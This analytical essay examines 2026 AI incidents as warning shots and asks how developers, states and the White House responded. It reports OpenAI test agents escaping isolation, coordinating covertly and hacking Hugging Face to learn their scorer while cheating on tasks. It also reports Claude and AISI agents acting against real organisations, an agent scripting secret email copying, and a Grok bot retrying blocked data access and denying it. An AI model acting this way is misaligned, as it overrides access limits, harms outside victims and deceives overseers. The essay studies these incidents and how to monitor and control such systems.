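A dangerous AI model may also be harder to recover than a dangerous drug. FDA staff tracked down nearly 98 percent of the elixir bottle by bottle, including one that a woman had thrown into an alley, but nobody could recover the copies of an open-weight model this way.

Finally, AI changes faster than the products in these cases. The IAEA's advisers took six years to correct their account of Chernobyl, but the correction was useful because reactors of the same design were still running. When the NTSB reported on Uber after 20 months, the company had already replaced the software that was driving when its car hit Elaine Herzberg. The findings about that software mattered less by then, but the findings about supervision still applied. Any company could check whether it had a safety department, whether its last safeguard was one tired or bored person, and whether anybody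 watched the videos of its operators.

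## What followed when more careful developers failed in 2026?

The AI failures of 2026 that people most often called warning shots happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the two best scores in that year's AI Safety Index, and at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests other organisations' models. They are therefore evidence about whether careless developers fail first, and about how people react when a more respected developer fails. All of them began in planned tests, but the agents went on to act against real outsiders, so they count as incidents and not just test findings.

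### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several models could hack by running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It meant to keep each agent isolated, but some found a way to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents later obtained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems.

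OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks. Within hours they worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had done it. The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked.

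In fact the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing by it, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22 percent of the 898 exercises but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI found causes in both its training and its safeguards. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly searched their surroundings for hidden files and loopholes, and the training reinforced this. Other developers could easily have the same problem. OpenAI also had tools that it wasn't using. Running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI has monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests.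 The version of the monitors it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

### The failures that came to light afterwards

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Anthropic then checked its own hacking tests for similar incidents, and announced nine days later that three Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet and found the three incidents in six of them. Anthropic had told the models that the exercise was simulated and offline, but an outside company's test environment was misconfigured.

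Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests is the best evidence so far that one developer's failure can make another more careful. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* dates the earliest break-ins to April and notes that two of the three victims hadn't noticed them. The records had been available for about three months, but Anthropic searched them only after OpenAI disclosed its own escape. Anthropic could have treated that escape as irrelevant to its own tests, since it relied on a previously unknown software flaw, but it reviewed them and urged other laboratories to do the same.

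Meta also said in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios. The cases at Meta and Google involved Irregular, an outside company that runs such tests. In a statement in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, Irregular said that recent discoveries had pushed the industry to investigate more deeply, and it promised a white paper.

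AISI's experience is less encouraging. Its agents began acting against real people and organisations on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, and continued until 28 July. Cyber Daily quotes the institute's finding of 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, with one model responsible for 17 of the actions. One was Mythos 5's attempt to attack a software maintainer. All the attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real harm, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026).

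AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions to see the most they can do. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, and according to Out-Law, it hadn't explicitly told them what they must not do online. So a public warning about almost the same kind of test did not lead even a government safety institute to set tighter limits that week. But four days is very little time to redesign a test, and AISI began investigating within an hour of noticing the activity.

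### What the developers did next

OpenAI isolated the internal model and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, announcing the pause on 18 August. It said in *Path to Astra* the following month that it had also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff who receive the most severe alerts are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule addresses a mistake from 27 June, when on-call staff investigated suspicious agent activity and decided to let the test continue.

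At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Citing the Hugging Face attack, he argued that capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match that, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", as the news agency ANI reported. Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* summarises the essay and other leaders' warnings.

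Five days after the essay, OpenAI changed how it discloses failures. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a new framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and the first six reports under it. In one, a model in training wrote notes on 27 occasions telling itself that it did not need to be subservient. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

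Earlier in September, OpenAI had suffered some embarrassment when outsiders revealed that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) says OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months. The new framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still keep incidents to itself. But it has since disclosed at least one near miss that outsiders would have had trouble discovering. On 18 November, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, it reported that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them.

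In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were by then examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. A few days later Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests.

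Hindustan Times says AI companies keep calling for a slowdown but never seem to follow through. That is too harsh on OpenAI, which has paused twice and cancelled a release. Giving up a finished product shows more commitment than signing a statement. Still, the first pause lasted only two weeks, and the series continued after OpenAI shelved one version, since Gray Swan's safety tracker has later included GPT-6.2 Astra.

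### Prosecutors and the White House

The federal government relied mostly on voluntary action. President Trump had already signed an order in June creating a framework for vetting AI models (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*). On 29 September, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's report on the signing. The Associated Press reported that he also vowed that day never to "stifle" AI.

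A group of 15 states sought answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama sent a subpoena in August. On 16 November California sued, alleging that OpenAI had endangered the public and made misleading statements about its safety. The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the risky ones, according to AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

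The fines could be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 cases as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000. A court order on testing would matter much more. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

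### Objections to slowing down and to the word "rogue"

Even people who accepted the incident as a warning drew different lessons from it. Nate Soares told Ortutay and colleagues that it was a reason to stop making models smarter. OpenAI also called it a "warning shot", but concluded that the company needed better safeguards and should slow down when those safeguards fell behind. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described such incidents in October as early warning shots. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last.

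Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. According to ETV Bharat, he cited Meta's delay of a model called Muse over safety and security concerns as evidence that companies could act alone. His argument is reasonable if each company can judge its own risks, but two of the most respected companies had misjudged theirs in the weeks before.

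Some writers objected to how people described the incidents. In Techdirt, Glyn Moody called "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. The Indian Express reports similar criticism from two others. The researcher Eryk Salvaggio argues that words such as "scheming" imply intentions that the behaviour may not establish. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, accuses companies of "responsibility laundering". She says they present the system as autonomous and surprising when harm is spectacular, but as a tool that somebody misused when harm is mundane. Out-Law mentions a more cynical theory, that the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products.

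The stunt theory fits badly with the subpoena, the lawsuit and the lost release. Molnar's criticism is stronger, but it doesn't justify ignoring the incidents. If the agents weren't rogue, their developers are more clearly at fault, and other developers can learn from their ordinary testing failures. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had long doubted that AI would escape human control, take roughly this position. They still see little evidence that agents have persistent goals of their own, but they now admit that companies have implemented basic controls less well than they expected. They want companies to be liable for the harm their agents do.

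### Did the less careful developers change?

People usually expect careful developers to learn from incidents at careless ones. There is little sign that careless developers learned from the failures at careful ones in 2026.

Musk praised Amodei's essay and xAI signed the accord, but the company's products suggest that less has changed in practice. In November the security company NewCore reported that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents had made 31 unapproved attempts in five days to reach company data, including email and calendars. NewCore's own software blocked every attempt. One employee had turned down the bot's offers of recurring tasks four times in an afternoon, and it agreed to stop. The attempts resumed the next morning, and the bot denied making them when asked. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* reports that xAI blamed a background feature and added a setting to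 disable it, but left the feature on by default.

Another security company found that a Grok product for building apps had exposed sensitive data from thousands of users, including xAI. According to Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, xAI responded only after the researchers tagged Musk on X, and it took down its own exposed apps but not its customers'. This was a security flaw, not misalignment, but it shows how xAI treats outside warnings.

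xAI may have made some internal changes after Grok's antisemitic posts. *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026) describes a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who says xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. According to the complaint, he worked on reassessing Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies after those posts. He left in September 2025, within about two months of the incident, so it is hard to know how far this work got.

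Meta did more by disclosing a failure of its own and delaying a model, though only Meta knows how much the Hugging Face attack influenced the delay. No Chinese laboratory signed the White House accord, which was an American agreement. No Chinese laboratory or small developer appears to have announced a review like Anthropic's, though they may have tightened their tests privately. Small developers will eventually need to tighten theirs, because OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable hacking ability soon.

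### Why was the response stronger than the response to Grok?

Developers and prosecutors did much more in 2026 than they had after Grok's antisemitic posts a year earlier.

| | Grok, July 2025 | OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Anthropic's break-ins, disclosed July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Hateful and threatening posts | A break-in lasting days, with loss of some private data | Break-ins at three organisations |
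| Outside victim | People whom Grok abused | Hugging Face and users of other services | Three organisations, two of them unaware |
| Disclosure | Users saw the posts; xAI explained within days | Hugging Face reported the attack; OpenAI admitted its role five days later | Anthropic announced it after its own search |
| Capability of the system | A public chatbot | An unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol, both skilled at hacking | Three Claude models on hacking exercises |
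| Developer's response | Removed old instructions; launched its next model on schedule | Paused training and extended monitoring | Halted outside hacking tests and paused riskier training |
| Policy response | Letters from Congress, and a Pentagon contract within a week | State investigations, a lawsuit and a voluntary accord | The same voluntary accord |

The developers' reputation could explain part of this. A failure at a careful developer is stronger evidence of a cause that other developers share, so competitors have more reason to check their own systems. Anthropic's search is consistent with this reasoning.

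But almost everything else differed. Breaking into a company is a crime in most places, so prosecutors had more grounds to act than they had with Grok's posts. Hugging Face had its own staff, records and reasons to complain. The 2026 models could do far more damage, and they failed in a year when governments were already worried about AI and hacking. OpenAI also says it strengthened its safeguards partly because of the capabilities of its upcoming Astra model, a reason separate from the incident. Some of what looks like a response to a warning might have happened anyway.

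Comparing two groups of cases isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Suppose the groups differ in six ways: the developer's care, severity, the victim, disclosure, capability and the year. Any one of these differences, or any combination, could account for the stronger response. That gives 63 possible explanations, 31 of which leave out the developer's care. Counting OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as three separate cases helps very little, because OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search and probably influenced how people saw the later cases.

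The scandal over Grok's sexualised images is a useful comparison because it involved the same careless developer but differed in severity and victims. British, Californian and European authorities acted in January 2026. According to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), New Mexico sued Musk and his companies on 1 December, alleging that Grok had produced sexualised pictures of children in the state and that the companies had disregarded employees' warnings. Officials are therefore willing to act firmly against a less careful developer when there are identifiable victims and existing law covers the harm. But they acted against xAI for allowing misuse, which gave other developers less reason to look for misalignment in their own systems.

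The most informative case would be a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but carried out by a careless developer's agents. Grok Bot's attempts come closest, but they were blocked and did no damage. If that happened and competitors searched their own records within days, the developer's reputation would look much less important.

### Were these developers careful?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, thinks OpenAI was careless. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and speed above safety. The complaint, quoted in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

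In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. An alert on 27 June didn't stop the test. When agents caused an outage on 4 July, staff repaired the damaged service and restarted the hacking tests, because the people in charge didn't know what the first team had seen. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had reported the attack publicly. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

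OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. The reply is partly right, though it doesn't excuse the missed signals. AISI and Anthropic, or their contractors, also set up tests in ways that let agents reach real targets.

Slow detection alone is a poor measure of carelessness. xAI switched off Grok's replies about 16 hours after the faulty update. AISI took at most three days to notice its agents' activity, OpenAI eight days from the start of the break-in, and Anthropic about three months. xAI was fastest because Grok misbehaved in front of millions of people, while the others' agents worked out of sight, so its speed doesn't show that it was the most careful of the four.

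Careful developers also create some of these opportunities for accidents by testing. A company that never tests its models' hacking ability can't have an accident during such a test. One that does may run too few tests to see a rare failure. At Anthropic's rate of six bad runs in 141,006, a company that ran 1,000 similar tests would have about a 4 percent chance of even one bad run, assuming the runs were independent. To find that run, it would also need to keep the records and search them. The "80 known incidents" that Bonta cites are known because OpenAI counted and reported them.

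The outside review of OpenAI was also mixed. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, worked at OpenAI's offices over six days and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked the reviewers to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the signals its staff had missed. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the NTSB gets after a transport accident.

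METR has since asked for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. AISI has taken a step towards this by giving METR the transcripts of AISI's own incident to review independently, as Järviniemi and colleagues report.

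If carelessness means taking too few precautions for how capable one's systems are, a developer becomes less careful whenever its models improve faster than its safeguards, even if it cuts none of them. By that definition, OpenAI was a less careful developer in July 2026, at least when it tested an unusually persistent model without monitors, and the incident fits the expectation that careless developers fail first. But if every failure is treated as proof of carelessness, no incident can count against that expectation.

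To avoid this, somebody has to classify developers before they fail. The 2026 AI Safety Index did so, using evidence from before these failures came to light, and the most serious known failures so far came from developers near the top of its ranking. Careless developers may have had worse failures that nobody reported, but a good overall grade is evidently a poor guide to how careful a developer is in any particular activity.

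Judging each activity separately would be more useful. OpenAI protected its customers with safeguards that it didn't apply to its own tests, and xAI's failures mostly reached the public through its products. Someone who knew what OpenAI's staff had seen in late May, and who rated its products and its internal hacking tests separately that June, would have had good reason to put the tests in the careless group.

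## Would the warning come in time, and would the response help?

California sued OpenAI about four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Whether that was quick depends on how fast AI systems improve, and on how far careless developers trail the leaders when their own systems start to fail.

### How far behind are careless developers?

Nobody directly measures how far careless developers lag behind the most capable models. The closest substitute is the lag of open-weight models, since any team can download one and use it carelessly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measures this lag with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and calculated how long ago that model would have matched the best model of any kind. The lag averaged four months, compared with three in its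 earlier analysis of 2023 to 2025.

This test is lenient. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from resampled data and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it wins at least 5 percent of the time. If the open-weight model had to score higher outright, the lag would be six months. The real gap may be even larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies don't always release their best models.

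AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it only matched one released almost seven months earlier, though AISI ran fewer of these tests and considers them weaker evidence. The gap hasn't obviously kept shrinking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months. According to The Decoder, a joint British and American test found that a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, was ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models.

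These averages fit some careless developers much better than others. A team that connects a commercial model to its product has no lag once the model goes on sale. A large laboratory may have very little lag. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 in July 2025, level with OpenAI's o3 (147.3), which had come out 12 weeks earlier. A small team that needs a model to fit on an ordinary graphics card may be up to a year behind.

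The leading developers also have a head start that the public can't see. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and saw results for three internal models that were better than any public model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) A leader's internal model can cause an incident before any follower's model could.

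### How fast are the leaders improving?

METR's "time horizon" is the time a human expert would need for a task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A doubling time of four months (about 122 days) falls between the last two estimates.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues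 (2026) wrote in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

It is also unclear how much progress a given increase in task length represents. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of tasks AI could complete with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. If he is right, people have more time to respond than a four-month doubling time suggests.

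Neither the lag nor the doubling time measures how often systems misbehave or how careful their developers are. A model can catch up on benchmarks without becoming any more or less likely to disobey its users. A 10-hour time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long a system can safely work alone.

### A simple timing model

Suppose the leading developer reaches some dangerous capability in month 0, and has incidents involving it at a rate of h per month. A careless follower reaches the same capability L months later and has incidents at k times that rate. Only the leader can fail during the first L months, and the chance that it doesn't is e^(−hL). After that, the next incident is the follower's with probability k/(k+1). So the chance that the follower fails first is

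e^(−hL) × k/(k+1)

If the leader has one incident every 50 months on average (h = 0.02), the follower has five times as many (k = 5), and the lag is four months, the follower has the first incident with probability 0.77. The lag is close to the measured ones, but the other inputs are invented. If incidents are ten times as common (h = 0.2), the probability falls to 0.37, because the leader will often have an incident during its head start.

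Rare incidents therefore make a warning from the follower more likely, but they also delay it. With h = 0.02, if the leader has had no incident by month 4, the two developers together then average 0.12 incidents a month. The average wait is another 8.3 months, which puts the first incident near month 12. At a four-month doubling time, the leader's task length will have grown about eightfold since month 0. One time in ten, the wait lasts more than 19 months after month 4, by which point the task length will have grown more than fiftyfold since month 0.

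| Followers and lag (invented) | Chance a follower fails first, h = 0.02 | Same, h = 0.2 | Average month of first incident, if none before the followers start (h = 0.02) | Growth in leader's task length by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One follower, 4 months | 0.77 | 0.37 | 12.3 | 8.5-fold |
| Ten followers, 4 months | 0.91 | 0.44 | 5.0 | 2.4-fold |
| One follower, 12 months | 0.66 | 0.08 | 20.3 | 34-fold |
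| One follower, no lag | 0.83 | 0.83 | 8.3 | 4.2-fold |

Extra followers make the warning come much earlier, but they can't prevent failures during the leader's head start. However many followers there are, the chance that one of them fails before the leader can't exceed e^(−hL), which is 0.92 or 0.45 with a four-month lag, depending on h. A longer lag lowers that chance and delays the warning.

k depends on usage as well as carelessness. If the leader has twice as many incidents as the follower because it runs far more agents, k is 0.5 and the first probability drops from 0.77 to 0.31. The model also assumes constant rates and leaves out whether the first failure would be survivable. It is useful mainly for showing which assumptions matter.

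### How long do responses take?

The responses to the Hugging Face attack were fast by government standards. The table shows time since 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed its role, and is based on the same assumed doubling time of four months.

| Response in 2026 | Time taken | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces what it found in its own records | 9 days | 5% |
| OpenAI announces a pause in some training | 4 weeks | 17% |
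| Companies sign the White House accord | 10 weeks | 49% |
| California sues OpenAI | 17 weeks | 96% |

All of these took less than eight months, the average wait for an incident in the model. Companies can change their own rules in weeks, so most of the delay would come before the warning.

Binding rules are slower. California passed its reporting law in September 2025, but the state's first public summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027, at least 15 months later. If the length of tasks the leading developer's AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows about thirteenfold in that time. Even the American drug law of 1938, which Congress had been considering for years, took eight and a half months to pass after the first reports of deaths. If a law took that long after a warning in month 12, then by the time it passed, the leader's task length would have grown 37-fold since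 month 0.

### If capability becomes cheap

A cheap new training method could eliminate the lag. In August 2026, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* suggested that the simplest explanation for how such a small open-weight model could match the leading public American ones was that its developer, Z.ai, is very good at its job. Other developers might match them by copying a method or by training on a stronger model's outputs. The evidence so far doesn't show the lag disappearing, since Epoch AI's general figure for it rose slightly between its two analyses. But one important discovery could close the lag faster than any average would suggest.

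With no lag, the first warning in the model comes in month 8 rather than month 12, and is more likely to come from the follower. But the failure is also harder to survive, because defenders have less time to prepare. AISI values the lag because it lets defenders with access to the best closed models fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model able to exploit them.

Lower running costs could also lead to more incidents. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A careless developer could run about 45 times as many tasks for the same money, and would have about 45 times as many incidents if each task were equally likely to go wrong. AISI used advertised prices, so the real difference may be smaller.

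### Would a careless developer's incident meet the criteria?

The mid-2026 analysis that describes "frog boiling" sets eight criteria for a successful warning shot. It assumes that building superintelligence with current understanding would kill everyone, so it counts only responses that restrain AI development as successes. By that standard, a company that searches its own test records and improves its monitoring has not done enough. The criteria are still useful for identifying where a particular incident might fail to have an effect.

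The grades below are rough judgements about two kinds of incident at a careless developer.

| Criterion | A chatbot abuses people in public | An agent disrupts an essential service |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen | Pass | Uncertain |
| Early enough to act on | Pass | Uncertain |
| Visceral | Uncertain | Pass |
| Sudden | Pass | Pass |
| Unexpected | Fail | Uncertain |
| People attribute it to AI | Pass | Uncertain |
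| Causes hostility to further AI development | Fail | Uncertain |
| A suitable response is ready | Uncertain | Uncertain |

An incident can be technically serious without alarming the public. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut its pipeline. Drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved. A 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours was more sophisticated but made much less impression outside the security profession. An AI agent that closed petrol stations by accident would probably get more attention than one that skilfully broke into a data centre.

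A developer's carelessness makes an incident more likely but also less surprising, and the public may be angry at the company instead of at AI development, as it largely was with Grok. The cause of an incident is also harder to identify if the developer kept no records.

Developers can also easily redirect hostility. After a cyberattack or an engineered pandemic, they can say that the world needs better AI to defend itself, and they may be right. The event could still be a useful warning, but it could also increase investment in the systems that caused it.

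### A warning after the point of no return

Some AI safety researchers distinguish between a catastrophe and the point of no return that precedes it. By that point, AI systems might be too widespread, or too far outside human control, for anyone to prevent the catastrophe, even though daily life went on as usual and most people were content. A warning after that point would be useless even if everyone believed it.

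A warning is especially likely to come late for people who set a high bar for evidence. When asked what would change their mind, one researcher said an AI taking control of a data centre. That might well be too late, because the more alarming an event has to be, the more capable the system behind it probably is.

A study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and others, which brought together people who disagreed about AI risk, gives some idea of how strong a warning may need to be to change minds. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 0.1 percent. They would raise it to 1 percent if evaluators found an AI system that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but only to 0.25 percent after a series of worsening incidents that killed 100,000 people or did over $10 billion of damage.

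The second answer looks very stubborn, but it could also reflect confidence that the world would react strongly to so many deaths and so avoid anything worse. Surprisingly, a test result would move these sceptics more than a disaster would. Waiting for a careless developer to have an accident may be both more dangerous and less persuasive to people like them than running a good evaluation.

Nobody knows where a point of no return would be, or whether there is one. Suppose it came in month 12 of the timing model (with h = 0.02, k = 5 and a four-month lag). If a response took eight and a half months, the first incident would have to happen by month 3.5 for the response to finish in time, and the chance of that is 7 percent. If the response took one month, the chance would be 60 percent. With a point of no return in month 24, the chance would be 77 percent for the slower response and 91 percent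 for the faster one. Speed of response therefore matters most when there is little time, and people can improve it in advance, which they can't do with the date of the first incident.

### Preparing the response

Preparation can also make it easier to agree on a response. Governments are usually reluctant to act on a prediction, but after an incident campaigners can ask them to respond to something that has happened. If developers and officials decide beforehand which events would justify which measures, they have less reason to skew the decision, because they don't yet know which company will be embarrassed.

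Dario Amodei made a loose commitment of this sort before the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that much stronger action might be justified one day, but only if there were better evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed at the time. In September he called for the industry to pace itself. But he hadn't specified what evidence would be enough, so nobody could have held him to the earlier commitment.

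A more useful plan would name the trigger, the action, the deadline and the person with authority to act. For example, developers could agree that if any company's agent breaks into an outside system, the others will search their own records within a week and publish the results. A government could draft an emergency power to obtain logs and suspend a particular kind of test, and the power would expire after six months unless legislators renewed it. Plans also need to cover ambiguous incidents, since those are the most likely.

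*If Anyone Builds It* uses COVID-19 to show what can happen without preparation. Biologists still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. As of August 2025, research that makes viruses deadlier was continuing largely unrestricted around the world, although even a small chance of a leak might have seemed reason enough to ban it, and the subject had become more political. Lack of preparation was only part of the problem, because biosecurity experts had been warning about laboratory leaks for years. Their concern was well known, but they didn't have enough political support.

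The same page notes that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Some officials had already wanted to do so, and the attacks gave them the opportunity. A prepared plan can be powerful, but preparing one is also risky, because after a shock governments may adopt whichever plan is ready, whether or not it addresses the cause. A ban on small open-weight models, for instance, would not have stopped OpenAI's agents. Plans should therefore require some evidence about the cause before their most drastic parts take effect.

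### Responses that could do harm

A leading developer might respond to a careless rival's failure by speeding up. It could argue that somebody will build more capable systems anyway, and that the careful company should do so first. A larger lead would also give defenders more time to prepare. The size of the lead limits how much a developer can slow down alone. If its closest rivals are four months behind, a four-month pause lets them catch up, and even OpenAI's two-week pause would use up about a ninth of that lead if it stopped all progress.

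But racing shortens the time available to learn from any warning. If the leader's doubling time fell from four months to two, its task length would grow 72-fold by month 12 instead of 8.5-fold. A similar speed-up may already be happening for other reasons. According to Rodriguez, METR's best estimate is that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as a year ago, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public report. A leader that says it needs to stay ahead for safety should be able to show that it uses its lead to work on safeguards and defence, because otherwise the same argument would justify racing after any incident.

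New rules could also entrench large firms. If compliance costs $2 million a year, it would take 20 percent of revenue at a company with $10 million in annual revenue, but 0.02 percent at one with $10 billion. If small developers give up, more products will depend on a few models and share their flaws. Large companies would then have gained from a small rival's accident, which would give them a reason to exaggerate the next one.

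The defence is that minimum standards matter most for developers that wouldn't otherwise meet them, and that regulators can watch five companies more easily than 500. A developer's small size doesn't make an unsafe product acceptable. Governments could reduce the conflict by scaling duties to what a system can do and is connected to, and by paying for shared testing facilities. The worst known failures of 2026 happened at large companies, so rules that mainly burden small companies would be a poor response.

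Restrictions on open-weight models raise the same problem more acutely, because nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive believes that such systems can fend off millions of other attacks. A critic in the same article thinks this is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The case for restrictions is therefore strongest when they target the release of particular dangerous capabilities, rather than small developers or open models in general.

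The most passive response is to deliberately wait for an accident before acting. This has a reasonable defence. Early rules may address the wrong danger, and once in force they can be hard to remove. Real failures also provide evidence that no committee could have predicted.

Whether to wait depends on how likely a usable warning is. Let precautions cost c, let a disaster cost D, and let p be the chance that the danger is real. If it is real, q is the chance that no usable warning comes in time. Acting now costs c. Waiting costs, on average,

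p(1 − q)c + pqD

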